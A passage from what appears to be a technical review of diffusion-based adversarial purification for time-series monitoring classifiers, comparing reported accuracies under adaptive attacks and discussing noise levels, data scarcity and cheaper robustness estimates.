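Randomness may protect a monitoring system less than it protects a classifier that sees each input once. Collaert and colleagues submitted every attacked image to DiffPure ten times. Average accuracy under DiffHammer was 40.64%, but only 17.70% of images received the correct label every time. Even on clean images, this share was 73.69%. The grid purifier may process up to 30 overlapping windows a second. If it draws new noise for each window and one wrong label can trigger an action, an attacker gets many chances to trigger it. Combining the labels from several windows could reduce this risk.

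The trade-off between noise and detail also carries over, and it casts doubt on the grid purifier's noise level. The noise is about 1.6 times the largest change the attacker can make to a reading. In Liu and Wei's tests, this ratio is about 1.2 after 20 noising steps and 2.7 after 50, assuming the usual noise schedule and pixel scaling. At those levels, DDIM, the method the grid purifier uses, kept only 0.4% and 2.2% accuracy against an attacker who knew the noise. The grid classifier may be harder to fool, since it kept an F1 score of 38.1% under PGD without any purifier, whereas ordinary image classifiers usually fall to about zero, but the purifier's noise level still looks low for a defence against adaptive attacks.

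### What may differ

Exact gradients take little compute for the grid purifier, which runs its network only three times, and for the flow-matching radio purifier, which runs its network once. A thorough test would therefore take less compute than it does for image purifiers, and these purifiers would get less accidental protection from gradients that are hard to compute.

Training data are scarcer for time series than for images. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, while the grid study had 2,468 labelled windows in total. *PurSAMERE* warns that errors in the learned model can create false minima, where the search settles on an unrealistic image. A purifier trained on few recordings could also mistake a rare but genuine event for a disturbance and remove it. But scarce data can also hurt adversarial training, so the scarcity could favour either defence.

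Some time series are less locally smooth than images, which may limit how far they can be compressed. Liu and Wei cite estimates that small photographs, each stored as 3,072 numbers, vary in only about 30 independent ways. Densely sampled recordings of hand movements may vary in similarly few ways, but receiver noise makes radio recordings vary in every dimension.

Researchers could measure how much a purifier compresses perturbations before running a compute-intensive attack. This requires only pairs of purifications with the same noise, and no gradients. They could then estimate the pipeline's accuracy against an attacker who knows the noise by testing the undefended classifier at a correspondingly smaller perturbation budget. For three diffusion purifiers on CIFAR-10, these estimates were 27.8%, 45.3% and 10.2%, compared with measured accuracies of 23.7%, 34.9% and 10.9%. The estimate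 can be too high because it uses the average compression of random changes, while an attacker looks for the changes that the purifier compresses least.
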